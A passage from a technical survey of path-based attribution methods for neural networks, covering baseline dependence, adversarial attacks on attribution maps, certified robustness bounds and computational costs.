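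Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third if the gradients contain random noise that is equally strong everywhere on the line and unrelated from point to point. Simulations with three small functions gave matching results. For one of these, the linear function $x_1+x_2+x_3$, the method also halves the attributions. Their standard deviation falls only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the attributions. The method may do better if the useful gradients lie near the input, but Miglani and colleagues found that the outputs of image classifiers rise mostly in the first half of the line, where $G(\alpha)$ is smallest.

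Reveal-IG, Murphy and Shrestha's distributional method, averages the model's output over random inputs before it computes the attributions. For an image, it starts with independent random noise in every colour value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the network's input scale. Each mean gradually moves to the photograph's value while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. At each step, the method estimates how each pixel's means and standard deviations affect the average output, and credits the pixel with those effects. The attributions add up to the change in the average output, which is not exactly the change in the output for the photograph, because some noise remains at the end.

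This averaging reduces the influence of small irregularities on the straight line. In Murphy and Shrestha's test with a moving bump, the attribution still changed when the bump crossed the line, but by less than with Integrated Gradients. Averaging does not resolve how features should share an interaction. For $2a+b+4ab$, the average output under independent noise is $2\mu_a+\mu_b+4\mu_a\mu_b$, where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the means. If the means rise together from 0 to 1, Reveal-IG gives $(4,3)$, the same as Integrated Gradients, and does not show that the attribution to $a$ can range from 2 to 6 depending on the path.

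Averaging also doesn't always make an explanation more stable. Murphy and Shrestha shifted each input of three regression models in 50 random directions and recorded the largest relative change in its attributions. Attributions from Expected Gradients changed two to six times as much as those from Integrated Gradients, perhaps because each run draws new random baselines. Those from Reveal-IG changed less than those from Integrated Gradients on all three datasets.

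### Intervals and agreement between models

A search found no published method that reports each feature's lowest credit over a set of paths or baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek list the usual responses to baseline dependence: averaging over baselines, building sets of baselines, and weighting candidate baselines. The approaches most similar to conservative attribution keep the explanation method fixed and vary the model.

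In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute the lower and upper Shapley values a decision tree could give if a few more training cases with unknown labels arrived. If 20 of the 60 cases in a leaf (an end point of the tree) belong to the predicted class, the leaf's probability is 1/3. One extra case could change this to 20/61 or 21/61. With the tree's structure fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities, so its minimum uses the lower probability where the weight is positive and the upper one where it is negative. Under what they call the pessimistic principle, the extra cases also fall into whichever leaves are worst for the feature being explained. Each feature has its own worst case, so the lower values need not add up to any prediction. Every Shapley value in the interval is an average over feature orders, so the interval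 does not show how much the order matters.

Laberge and colleagues look for statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. They count a feature's attribution as positive only if its minimum over these models is above zero. To rank two features, they use the largest difference in importance over these models, which is the same kind of test as the exact one for paths. If the models disagree on the order, they leave the two features unranked.

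Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with five neural networks trained on data in which two features play identical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked them in the reverse order. Averaging the attributions puts the second feature above the first, but Laberge and colleagues leave the pair unranked and report only that both rank above a third feature. They also prove that any ranking all the models agree on also holds in the averaged explanation. The same is true of paths, because if $a$ gets more credit than $b$ on every path, it also does on average.

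Their study of house prices shows that attributions can differ between models even when they don't differ between paths. The models were sums of one-feature functions, for which every path gives the same attributions. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage seemed to have a clearly negative attribution, but its sign varied among models with nearly the same accuracy, so the method left it out. An auditor concerned about both sources of uncertainty would have to take the minimum over models and paths together, which can't be higher than the minimum over either alone.

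Tolerating less accurate models leaves fewer statements that all the models agree on. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of statements that remain against the tolerance and choose a tolerance at a bend in the curve, so that a slightly higher one would not overturn the statements they report. A user could choose a set of paths in the same way. In the running example, $a$ ranks above $b$ on every monotone path that passes through four evenly spaced points on the straight line. With three points the two features can tie, and with fewer $b$ can rank first.

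## How unstable is an attribution under a deliberate attack?

The searches described so far help a person explain a model, but an attribution attack uses the same tools to mislead that person. For example, a doctor might use an attribution map to check whether a network relied on the tumour in a scan. A barely visible change to the scan could make the map highlight a different region, even though the network's diagnosis stays the same.

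Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit the first such attack to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou. It works like an attack on predictions but has a different objective. If $A(x)$ is the map for the original image $x$ and $D$ measures how much two maps differ, each step is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_k} D\big(A(x_k),A(x)\big),$$

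where $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker also keeps the total change to each pixel below a limit and the predicted class the same. A later attack by Dombrowski and colleagues steers the map towards a pattern chosen in advance.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied the first attack to a network that recognises flowers. For a photograph of a windflower, only one of the 1,000 pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients attributions was still in the top 1,000 after the attack, although the network still classified the image correctly. The average overlap over the whole test set was 8 per cent. On three datasets of smaller images (handwritten digits, clothing and traffic signs), 39 to 54 per cent of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100. These figures are for Integrated Gradients, which Ghorbani and colleagues had found to be more robust than related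 methods.

### Curvature

A model's output can be almost flat while its gradient changes quickly. Consider

$$f(a,b)=a+b+0.01\sin\big(100(a-b)\big),$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The sine adds a ripple that never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the partial derivatives are $1+\cos(100(a-b))$ and $1-\cos(100(a-b))$, which swing between 0 and 2. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the derivatives stay at 2 and 0 and the attributions are $(2,0)$. If an attacker moves the input to about $(1.022,0.978)$, the new line cuts across the ripple, and the attributions become $(0.80,1.19)$. The ranking has reversed, while the output has fallen only from 2 to 1.99.

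Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, makes this possible. A ripple of height $h$ and frequency $k$ has slopes of up to $hk$ and second derivatives of up to $hk^2$, here 100. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues credit Dombrowski and colleagues with linking the vulnerability of explanations to large curvature in the network's output (*Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients*, 2024). Myana and colleagues trace the irregular gradients to training, which usually rewards correct outputs without constraining the gradient with respect to the input.

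A map consists of first derivatives, so the attacker needs second derivatives to change it. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search.

### Changes that the network ignores

Simpson and colleagues construct their attack with algebra instead of a search. They consider networks that first multiply the input by a matrix $W$. If $W$ has fewer independent rows than the input has features, there are directions $u$ with $Wu=0$, and moving the input along them never changes the output. The attributions do change, however, and Simpson and colleagues prove that

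$$\mathrm{IG}(x-u,\;x')=\mathrm{IG}(x,\;x'+u).$$

Moving the input in an ignored direction therefore has the same effect as moving the baseline the opposite way.

The earlier lender's score, $3\times\text{income}-\text{debt}$, stays the same when debt rises by three times as much as income. If an applicant moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,1.3)$, the score stays at 2, but the attributions against a zero baseline change from $(3,-1)$ to $(3.3,-1.3)$. Keeping the applicant at $(1,1)$ and moving the baseline to $(-0.1,-0.3)$ gives the same new attributions. The construction works for any fixed baseline, as long as the direction that leaves the score unchanged involves a feature with a nonzero average gradient.

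This attack is much weaker than one that exploits curvature. Each point on the shifted path differs from its counterpart on the old path by an ignored change, so the gradients along the two paths are identical. A feature's credit changes only because the feature travels a slightly different distance, and a 10 per cent change in that distance changes the credit by 10 per cent. Simpson and colleagues count any difference between the two explanations as a success, however small, and report no experiments. If the rows of $W$ span all input directions, no ignored direction exists.

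### Rigging the reference data

An attacker can also leave the input unchanged and choose the data it is compared with. Baniecki and Biecek include biased sampling of data in their list of the ten most common attacks on explanations. Shapley values are vulnerable to this attack when a background dataset supplies the values of absent features, because whoever picks the dataset influences the result.

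Suppose a lender's score is $3\times\text{income}-2g$, where $g$ is 1 for members of some group and 0 for others. Half the population belongs to the group, and the average income is 1 in both halves. A member with an income of 1 scores 1, while the population average is 2. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the background average. With the whole population as background, income gets 0 and group membership gets $-1$, so the explanation reveals the discrimination.

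Now the lender uses only group members as background, chosen so that their average income is $\frac43$. Their average score is still 2, the same as the population's. Income now gets $-1$ and group membership gets 0. These attributions add up correctly, but they make the applicant's low score seem entirely due to income. To notice the manipulation, an auditor would have to compare the background's incomes or group membership with the population's.

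The trick also works with averaged baselines. Expected Gradients gives the same attributions as the Shapley value in both cases, because for a linear model it also multiplies each coefficient by the input's distance from the average baseline. Even in a nonlinear model, a feature gets zero attribution if it has the same value in every baseline as in the input. Conservative attributions don't prevent this if the lender chooses the set of baselines, because baselines that all match the input's group membership would give that feature an attribution range of 0 to 0.

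### Training against the worst nearby point

Robust Attribution Regularization, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the network so that attacks on its attributions have less effect. Let $\ell$ be the training loss for an example $x$ with its correct label. During training, the method searches for the nearby point $\tilde x$ that produces the largest attributions when Integrated Gradients explains the change in loss from $x$ to $\tilde x$. It then minimises

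$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\tilde x\text{ near }x}\; s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,\tilde x)\big),$$

where $s$ measures the size of the attributions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If $s$ simply adds up the attributions, completeness turns the penalty into the change in loss, $\ell(\tilde x)-\ell(x)$. With $\lambda=1$, the two terms $\ell(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\max_{\tilde x\text{ near }x}\ell(\tilde x).$$

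This is ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst nearby point. But large attributions can cancel in a plain sum, so attributions of 5 and $-5$ add nothing to the penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer the sum of absolute values, which would give a penalty of 10. One version, IG-SUM-NORM, adds this sum to the adversarial loss.

For networks with a single layer and a standard type of loss, the two measures of size give the same objective. The worst nearby point moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so none of the attributions are negative and they can't cancel each other out.

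The table shows the average overlap between the most important features before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| clothing | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| traffic signs | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| flowers | 8% | 56% | 66% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement on flowers and traffic signs, but little of it on clothing. It also narrowed the gap between ordinary and boundary-based maps. Compared with standard training, IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1 to 5 percentage points. Another version, IG-NORM, penalizes only the sum of absolute values. It had a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on clothing and flowers, so the claim that the new objectives are consistently better holds only for IG-SUM-NORM. Training also left much of the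 penalty in place. On handwritten digits, IG-NORM typically ended with a loss of about 1 and a penalty term of 10 to 20.

A small penalty does not guarantee a stable map, because the penalty concerns the short path from $x$ to $\tilde x$, while the user's map comes from a long path that starts at a distant baseline. If we treat the ripple model's output as the loss, the attributions from $(1,1)$ to the attacked point are only about 0.018 and $-0.027$, yet the same attack changed each attribution from the zero baseline by more than 1. The area formula explains the difference, since the baseline, the original input and the attacked input form a thin triangle, and the mixed partial derivative inside it is large enough to move a whole unit of credit.

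### Upper bounds on the change

Tests with known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, therefore try to bound the effect of every change up to a given size $\varepsilon$. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of the attributions with respect to the input. For plain gradients, this is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, so it measures curvature directly. If the attributions change linearly near the input, a change of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ alters them by at most

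$$\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $H$, the greatest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector.

Requiring the label to stay the same does not lower this bound in their analysis, because two opposite changes both reach the maximum. The analysis treats the boundary with the second most likely class as flat, and a flat boundary can rule out only one of the two changes.

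In tests on six kinds of robustly trained network and three datasets of small images, attacks changed between 0 and 6.2 per cent of the attributions by more than the bound. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 0.024 and the average bound was 0.169. To cover the exceptions, Wang and Kong multiply the bound by a correction factor calculated from the actual change in the worst direction according to $H$. The corrected bound held in every test, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in other directions, because the factor is calculated from only one.

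The guarantee assumes linearity, which fails in the ripple model. At $(1,1)$, the largest singular value for Integrated Gradients is 2. The attack moves the input by 0.032, so the bound on the change in attributions is 0.064, but the actual change is 1.69. Robustly trained networks tend to be smoother than standard ones, so a test on them is more likely to support the assumption.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, drop the assumption and change the explanation. Their smoothed attribution $h(x)$ is the average of the attributions at random points in a ball of radius $r$ around the input. The balls around the original and the attacked input may overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can make the two averages differ. If $M$ is an upper limit on the size of an attribution vector, $V_S$ the volume of one ball and $V_U$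 the volume that lies in exactly one of the two, the averages differ by at most $B=MV_U/V_S$. Their theorem states that the cosine similarity of the two averages is at least

$$T=\frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2+B^2}} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps differ only in scale and 0 when they are at right angles. For changes of up to 0.5, the reported guarantees range from 0.30 to 0.64 on handwritten digits and from 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet. A similarity of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the maps could still differ greatly.

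The theorem is false as stated, however, because its formula assumes that the worst change is at right angles to $h(x)$. A change that points partly against $h(x)$ turns the vector further. A counterexample is the single-feature function $f(x)=|x|$ with its gradient as the attribution, which is $-1$ to the left of zero and 1 to the right. With $r=1$, the smoothed attribution is 0.1 at $x=0.1$ and $-0.1$ at $x=-0.1$. The cosine similarity is therefore $-1$, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

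The correct limit is $\sqrt{1-B^2/\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$, the form that Wang and Kong used in 2023. It applies only if $B$ is smaller than $\lVert h(x)\rVert$, which requires a $T$ above 0.71. All the published values of $T$ are lower, so the argument gives no guarantee about direction in any of the reported cases. None of the 200,000 attacked digit images in each setting fell below the stated limit, but this evidence comes from particular attacks and doesn't prove that the limit holds for others.

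Smoothing may still help in practice. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps before and after an attack from 0.17 to 0.38, but it slightly lowered the correlation for three robustly trained networks.

### Weighting features by a softmax

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, keeps the straight-line path and changes how each step's credit is divided. At step $k$ the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$. ERIG gives feature $i$ the share

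$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. This formula, a softmax, gives the most even weights for which the weighted average of the squared derivatives still reaches a chosen level. A low temperature concentrates credit on the features with the largest derivatives, and a high one spreads it out. The shares add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the total change in output.

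When an attack alters the input, ERIG's attributions change for two reasons. The output rises by different amounts along the new path, which Myana and colleagues call the model response, and the shares change because the gradients differ, which they call the weight variation. If the output changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance, the gradient by at most $L_g$, and the path has length $P$, then for a small attack of size $\lVert\eta\rVert$ the two effects are at most about

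$$\Big(L_f+\tfrac12L_gP\Big)\lVert\eta\rVert
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{L_f^2L_gP}{2\tau}\,\lVert\eta\rVert .$$

Raising the temperature lowers only the second limit. The constants are impractical to compute for deep networks, so Myana and colleagues chose $\tau=3$ by experiment.

The attack maximises the cosine difference between the original and altered attribution maps, with a penalty if the label changes. It takes 100 steps from each of three random starting points, and each image's score is the largest change among the three results. The table gives the median over the images for six ImageNet networks. Absolute figures are Euclidean distances between maps, and relative figures are the percentage change in the map divided by the percentage change in the image. IDGI is an earlier method that makes each feature's share proportional to its squared derivative.

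| Network | IG, absolute | IDGI, absolute | ERIG, absolute | IG, relative | IDGI, relative | ERIG, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2.04 | 0.033 | 0.00013 | 117 | 65 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.025 | 0.00090 | 65 | 78 | 14 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.009 | 0.00091 | 41 | 40 | 11 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.037 | 0.00032 | 52 | 58 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 1.17 | 0.030 | 0.00023 | 66 | 66 | 4.1 |
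| DeiT3 | 1.39 | 0.033 | 0.00014 | 78 | 62 | 1.9 |

ERIG is the most stable in every row. Myana and colleagues report that it is about 90 times more stable than the next-best method on average, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than Integrated Gradients. The average of 90 combines the relative measure with two measures that depend on the absolute size of the maps. On the relative measure alone, the advantage averages about 22 times and ranges from 4 to 63.

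The attack may also have missed ERIG's worst case. For ViT-Base, it produced a relative change of 4.4, less than the 4.9 that Myana and colleagues found in a separate test with 50 random changes per image.

Myana and colleagues left Guided Integrated Gradients out of the attack because a tiny change to the input can change which pixels it selects and make the attributions jump, so gradient ascent has no reliable direction to follow. The method is therefore hard to attack with gradients, but it is still unstable, as its abrupt switch on the product $ab$ showed earlier. In the test with random changes, it had a larger relative change than Integrated Gradients on four of the six networks. They also left out Blur Integrated Gradients, which uses blurred copies of the image as its path, because attacking it would take too much computation.

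### Equal credit for every feature

A user can make ERIG as stable as they like by raising the temperature $\tau$. If $\tau$ is very large, every exponent is close to zero and every feature gets nearly the same share. The table shows the method applied to the running example, $2a+b+4ab$ from all zeros to all ones, with a third feature $c$ that the model ignores.

| Method | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ | Credit of $c$ |
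|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ERIG, $\tau=3$ | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ERIG, $\tau=100$ | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| ERIG, $\tau$ without limit | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

In the last row, an attacker who keeps the output at 7 cannot change the attributions at all, but the ignored feature $c$ gets as much credit as the others. At any finite temperature, $c$ still gets some credit because the softmax of a zero derivative is positive, so ERIG violates the dummy axiom. With $\tau=3$, ERIG also gives $a$ more than 6 units, the most $a$ can get on any monotone path.

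What counts as a large temperature depends on the size of the gradients, and for images these are small. When $g_i^2$ is much smaller than $\tau$, the share of feature $i$ among $N$ features is approximately

$$w_i\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{g_i^2-\overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the average squared derivative. The features differ only slightly from an even split, but their order does not depend on $\tau$. Rescaling the map for display then makes the small differences visible again. A nearly flat map can therefore do well in tests that use only the ranking of the pixels, where ERIG roughly matches its strongest competitors.

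The published figures suggest that $\tau=3$ is already in this range. For ResNet-101, combining the stability measures implies that an image's Euclidean length is about 180,000 times that of its ERIG map. A normalised image with 150,528 colour values has a length of around 388, so the map's length is about 0.002. If the class probability rose by 0.8 along the path and ERIG split this evenly over all the colour values, the map's length would be 0.0021, the shortest possible for that total. The two lengths are close, which indicates that most of the map is a constant, though this is a rough estimate from medians. Adding the same constant to every attribution makes a map look more stable, even on the relative measure, but the ranking stays just as fragile. Measuring the overlap of the top-ranked pixels after an attack, as Chen and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

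Two other results from Myana and colleagues show that stability and quality are different properties. On a ViT-B network that recognises cat and dog breeds, ERIG's map had the largest relative change of the six methods compared when the image was randomly changed, although its absolute change was the smallest. They also tested a version that gives each share the sign of its derivative. On all six ImageNet networks, its maps overlapped better with the labelled objects but were less stable. For DeiT3, the overlap doubled from 0.12 to 0.25, while the largest change in the map under random perturbations grew about 200-fold.

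Chen and colleagues write that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, but that a model with brittle attributions can never be trusted. The equal split shows that the first claim is right, but the second is too strong for a model like the ripple function. Its output is very nearly $a+b$, so its predictions are reliable near $(1,1)$, and only the attributions computed from its gradients are brittle.

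## What does the search cost?

Searching for a baseline, a path or an attack requires many gradients, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. The running time also depends on how many of these gradients must be computed one after another, because a graphics processor (GPU) can process dozens of images at once. Integrated Gradients can compute its gradients in parallel because the two endpoints fix all $m$ points on the straight line in advance. A search usually has to compute the gradient at one point before it can choose the next.

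### Gradients in parallel and in sequence

Guided Integrated Gradients also needs about $m$ gradients, but it needs them one after another. Myana and colleagues timed both methods on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using a ResNet-101, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and batches of 64. Integrated Gradients took 1.6 milliseconds per step and Guided Integrated Gradients took 31.7, about 20 times as long. Their own method, ERIG, keeps the straight line and took 2.0 milliseconds. Blur Integrated Gradients took 9.4, because it has to blur the image at every step. (They shorten its name to BIG, which in other papers means Boundary-based Integrated Gradients.)

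The factor of 20 depends on the network and the GPU. On an older GTX 1080 Ti, Zhuo and Ge found that Guided Integrated Gradients took 4.5 times as long as the straight-line path for photographs, 7 times for maps of faults on silicon wafers and 17 times for short written questions. This is probably because a single photograph keeps most of an older GPU busy, while a small text network leaves much of it idle unless it processes many inputs at once.

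Kapishnikov and colleagues write that Guided Integrated Gradients cannot run in parallel for a single input, which is true of the version without anchors. With $K$ anchors, the ends of the $K+1$ segments are known in advance, so software could compute the segments in parallel. For 20 anchors and 200 steps, the longest run of gradients computed one after another would be about 10 instead of 200. But a path with that many anchors stays close to the straight line, so the user would gain speed but lose most of the search.

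Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) needs two gradients at every step, one for the true class and one for the false class it is approaching. With 20 false classes and at most $m$ steps for each, it computes up to $40m$ gradients, or fewer if a search reaches its class early. Using all 999 false classes in ImageNet would require up to $1{,}998m$. With $m=20$ and 20 false classes, Pan and colleagues report about 15 seconds per image on a GTX 1080, so all 999 would take more than 12 minutes at the same rate.

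The searches for different classes are independent, so Pan and colleagues expect that running them in parallel would cut the time from 15 seconds to under one second. That would require a batch of 20 images to take about as long as a single image. Zhuo and Ge's times for the same type of network on a similar GPU suggest that batching makes the computation at most 4.5 times faster, so three or four seconds seems more realistic on that hardware.

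At each of its $m$ steps, IG2 computes one gradient to extend its path and another to integrate along it. It averages over about ten references, so it needs about $20m$ gradients in total. Zhuo and Ge used 500 steps for ImageNet, or about 10,000 gradients, and measured 108 seconds per photograph. They put the running time at 10 to 20 times that of Integrated Gradients or Expected Gradients. The factor was 13 for photographs, but for the written questions IG2 took 38 times as long as plain Integrated Gradients. Fewer steps may be enough, since they found that the map hardly changes once the search has converged.

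Even this is fast compared with estimating Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method, took 3,150 seconds per photograph on the same GPU, although it divided each one into only 169 regions.

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) needs far more gradients to find its baseline than to integrate along its path. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues ran one attack with seven limits on the size of the change to the image, a second attack with one limit, and a third with two loss functions. Each run can take 100 steps, so the search may need about 1,000 gradients, while the integral uses 20 points. For a network smoothed with random noise, each search step needed gradients at 50 noisy copies of the image, up to 2,000 gradients in all, and they cut the test from 1,500 images to 500.

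The table lists the maximum number of gradients for one image and the number of rounds that must run sequentially if everything else runs in parallel. The A100 times are Myana and colleagues' average times per step multiplied by 200. The GTX times are for Inception-v3 with 500 steps, unless the table gives another number.

| Method | Gradients | Rounds in sequence | A100, ResNet-101 | GTX 1080 Ti or 1080 |
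|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | $m$ | 1 | 0.32 s | 8.1 s |
| ERIG | $m$ | 1 | 0.40 s | – |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | $m$ | $m$ | 6.3 s | 37 s |
| AGI, 20 classes | $40m$ | $m$ | – | 15 s ($m=20$, classes in sequence) |
| IG2, 10 references | $20m$ | $m$ | – | 108 s |
| BIG | about 1,000, then 20 | about 100 | – | – |
| MFABA | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 | – | – |
| AttEXplore | $20m$ | $m$ | – | – |

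MFABA needs so few gradients because it stops as soon as the label changes, but it has to compute them in sequence. If each took as long as a step of Guided Integrated Gradients on the A100, an explanation would take 0.13 to 0.35 seconds, about as long as computing 200 gradients along a straight line. AttEXplore can process its 20 altered copies of the image in a batch, so they increase the running time less than they increase the number of gradients.

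SAMP searches in both directions, so it needs two gradients per step. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.235 seconds for the extended version, SAMP++, compared with 0.207 for Integrated Gradients and 0.344 for Guided Integrated Gradients. They do not state the hardware. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and the network had five layers, so fixed overheads may account for much of the time.

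### Why exact search is out of reach

All these searches are approximations. BIG is defined by the nearest decision boundary, and Wang and colleagues note that finding it exactly is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks. Each ReLU in such a network is either on or off. Once we fix these states, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to compute. But 30 ReLUs that could be in either state allow up to $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion, and each further ReLU doubles that maximum.

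NP-hard means that a fast method for every such network would also give fast methods for many other problems, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. This is a worst-case result, so a program may still find the exact boundary of a small network. For a ResNet-50, the closest adversarial example that the attacks find may be farther away than the nearest boundary, and the line from it may cross pieces of the network that BIG was meant to leave out.

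Minimizing the objective of Guided Integrated Gradients exactly requires the gradient at every possible input. For a 28 by 28 image with only ten brightness levels per pixel, that would be $10^{784}$ gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that taking more steps and changing a smaller fraction of pixels in each brings the result closer to the true value of Guided Integrated Gradients. That value comes from following the greedy rule exactly, but the greedy rule can miss the minimum of the objective, as it did for $3a^2b-3ab^2$.

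SAMP searches a finite set of paths, but by the earlier formula, $d!/(s!)^n$, even ten features moved two at a time give

$$\frac{10!}{(2!)^5}=113{,}400$$

paths, and 20 features give about $2.4\times10^{15}$. These numbers overstate the work, however, because many paths pass through the same inputs. Two paths that have moved the same features so far, in whatever order, have reached the same point and can share its gradient.

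Moving ten features in pairs can produce only 512 different inputs, including the baseline and the final input. SAMP's criterion, the variance of the attributions, is a sum with one term per feature, so dynamic programming can build the best path from the best partial paths. For basic SAMP, this would take 511 gradients, compared with 5 for the greedy search. For 20 features, it would take 524,287, which is feasible for a small network for tabular data. Each additional pair of features quadruples the number, so exact search remains impossible for images.

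For small problems, the exact search may be worth the extra gradient evaluations. In the running example, $f=2a+b+4ab$ on the unit square, SAMP uses two gradients and misses the path with the greater variance. A third gradient would be enough to compare both one-at-a-time paths and find it.

### What an incomplete search can show

If a search finds a path on which a feature's credit is negative, then the credit can be negative, however the path was found. But such a path may exist even if the search doesn't find one, because the result depends on the search procedure and its settings.

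Wang and colleagues' boundary search shows that a single attack can be misleading even when it almost always succeeds. On a standard ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their first attack found an adversarial example for 98.7 per cent of the images, at an average distance of 0.412. Adding the second attack left the success rate the same but cut the average distance to 0.120, so the first attack alone would have put the baselines more than three times too far away. The third attack changed nothing for any of the six networks tested, which is encouraging, but the true average distance could still be smaller than 0.120.

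The ImageNet photographs on which the search fails still have a boundary, because a straight line from a photograph to any image with a different label has to cross one. A program could locate a crossing by repeatedly halving the line, which takes a few forward passes and no gradients. That crossing may be far from the photograph, but it lies on a boundary, unlike the last point of a failed attack. Wang and colleagues limited the search's total change to 1.1 for the standard network and 6 for the adversarially trained networks, and they attribute the higher success rates on the adversarially trained networks to the wider limit.

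Searching over paths for longer can lower the smallest credit found for a feature, but without a proven lower bound, another path may still give that feature less credit.

### Searches that need second derivatives

Attacking an attribution takes more computation than attacking a prediction because it requires second derivatives. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full matrix of second derivatives has about 23 billion entries, but the attacker only needs its product with a single vector. Computing that product takes a few times as much computation as a gradient, and Integrated Gradients requires it at every point on the path.

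The attack by Myana and colleagues takes 300 steps. If each map uses 200 gradients, one image requires 60,000 gradients and as many of these products. The gradients alone would take about a minute and a half on the A100. The points on a straight line can still share a batch, but this is no longer possible when the explanation method searches for its own path, because the attacker also has to track how each step of that search depends on the one before.

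Geodesic Integrated Gradients needs a similar amount of computation for images. It penalises large gradients along the path, so minimising this penalty by gradient descent requires second derivatives at every point in every round. For models with few features, such as the one in the crescent experiment, the method uses sampled points. That experiment used 10,000, which is a lot for one explanation, but the method can compute their gradients in parallel and reuse the same points for many inputs.

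At each step, FRInGe solves a system of equations with one unknown per colour value. The system's matrix combines the gradients of all the class probabilities. Computing these gradients separately would take up to 1,000 backward passes per step on ImageNet, but a solver that needs only products with the matrix can avoid this. The simplified version, FRInGe-B, can solve the system with a short formula.

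### What a fixed budget buys

A user who can compute 200 gradients can put them all on one straight line, divide them among several baselines or noisy copies of the image, or use them for a search. More points on the line only make the sum more accurate, and they help little once the attributions add up to within a few per cent of the change in output. Myana and colleagues treat 20 points per line as the minimum for a reliable sum, so 200 gradients are enough for ten lines.

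Kapishnikov and colleagues compared using extra baselines with using a search. Their score is the chance that a pixel inside a region marked by human annotators gets a higher attribution than a pixel outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The score measures agreement with the annotators, whose regions may not match what the network used. All methods took 200 steps per baseline.

| Method and baseline | Gradients | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retinal scans |
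|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black | 200 | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 400 | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Integrated Gradients, two random images | 400 | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Guided, no anchors, black | 200 | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors, black | 200 | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

For ordinary photographs, the search raised the score more than a second baseline did and used half as many gradients. For retinal scans, extra baselines lowered the score, and the search without anchors lowered it much further. The result could change if the methods were compared by running time, because Integrated Gradients could have used about 20 baselines in the time that Guided Integrated Gradients took on the A100. The experiment did not test that many. SmoothGrad, which averages straight-line maps over noisy copies of the image and can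 run in parallel, scored 0.773 on ImageNet, well above the search, but only 0.637 on the retinal scans.

Searching for a path also did not reliably make the maps more stable. Myana and colleagues gave each method 200 gradients, with 20 steps on each of ten noisy copies of the image, and measured how much the averaged maps changed when the image changed slightly. Relative to the change in the image, the maps from Guided Integrated Gradients changed more than those from Integrated Gradients on four of six networks.

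Using more false classes in AGI takes more computation, and the benefit of each extra class soon shrinks. Pan and colleagues restored pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and measured how quickly the true class's score rose. On Inception-v3, each additional class improved the result by about 0.014 up to the tenth class and by 0.003 from there to the twentieth. With ten classes, AGI used up to 400 gradients and scored 0.532, slightly below the 0.537 that the plain gradient method scored using one gradient.

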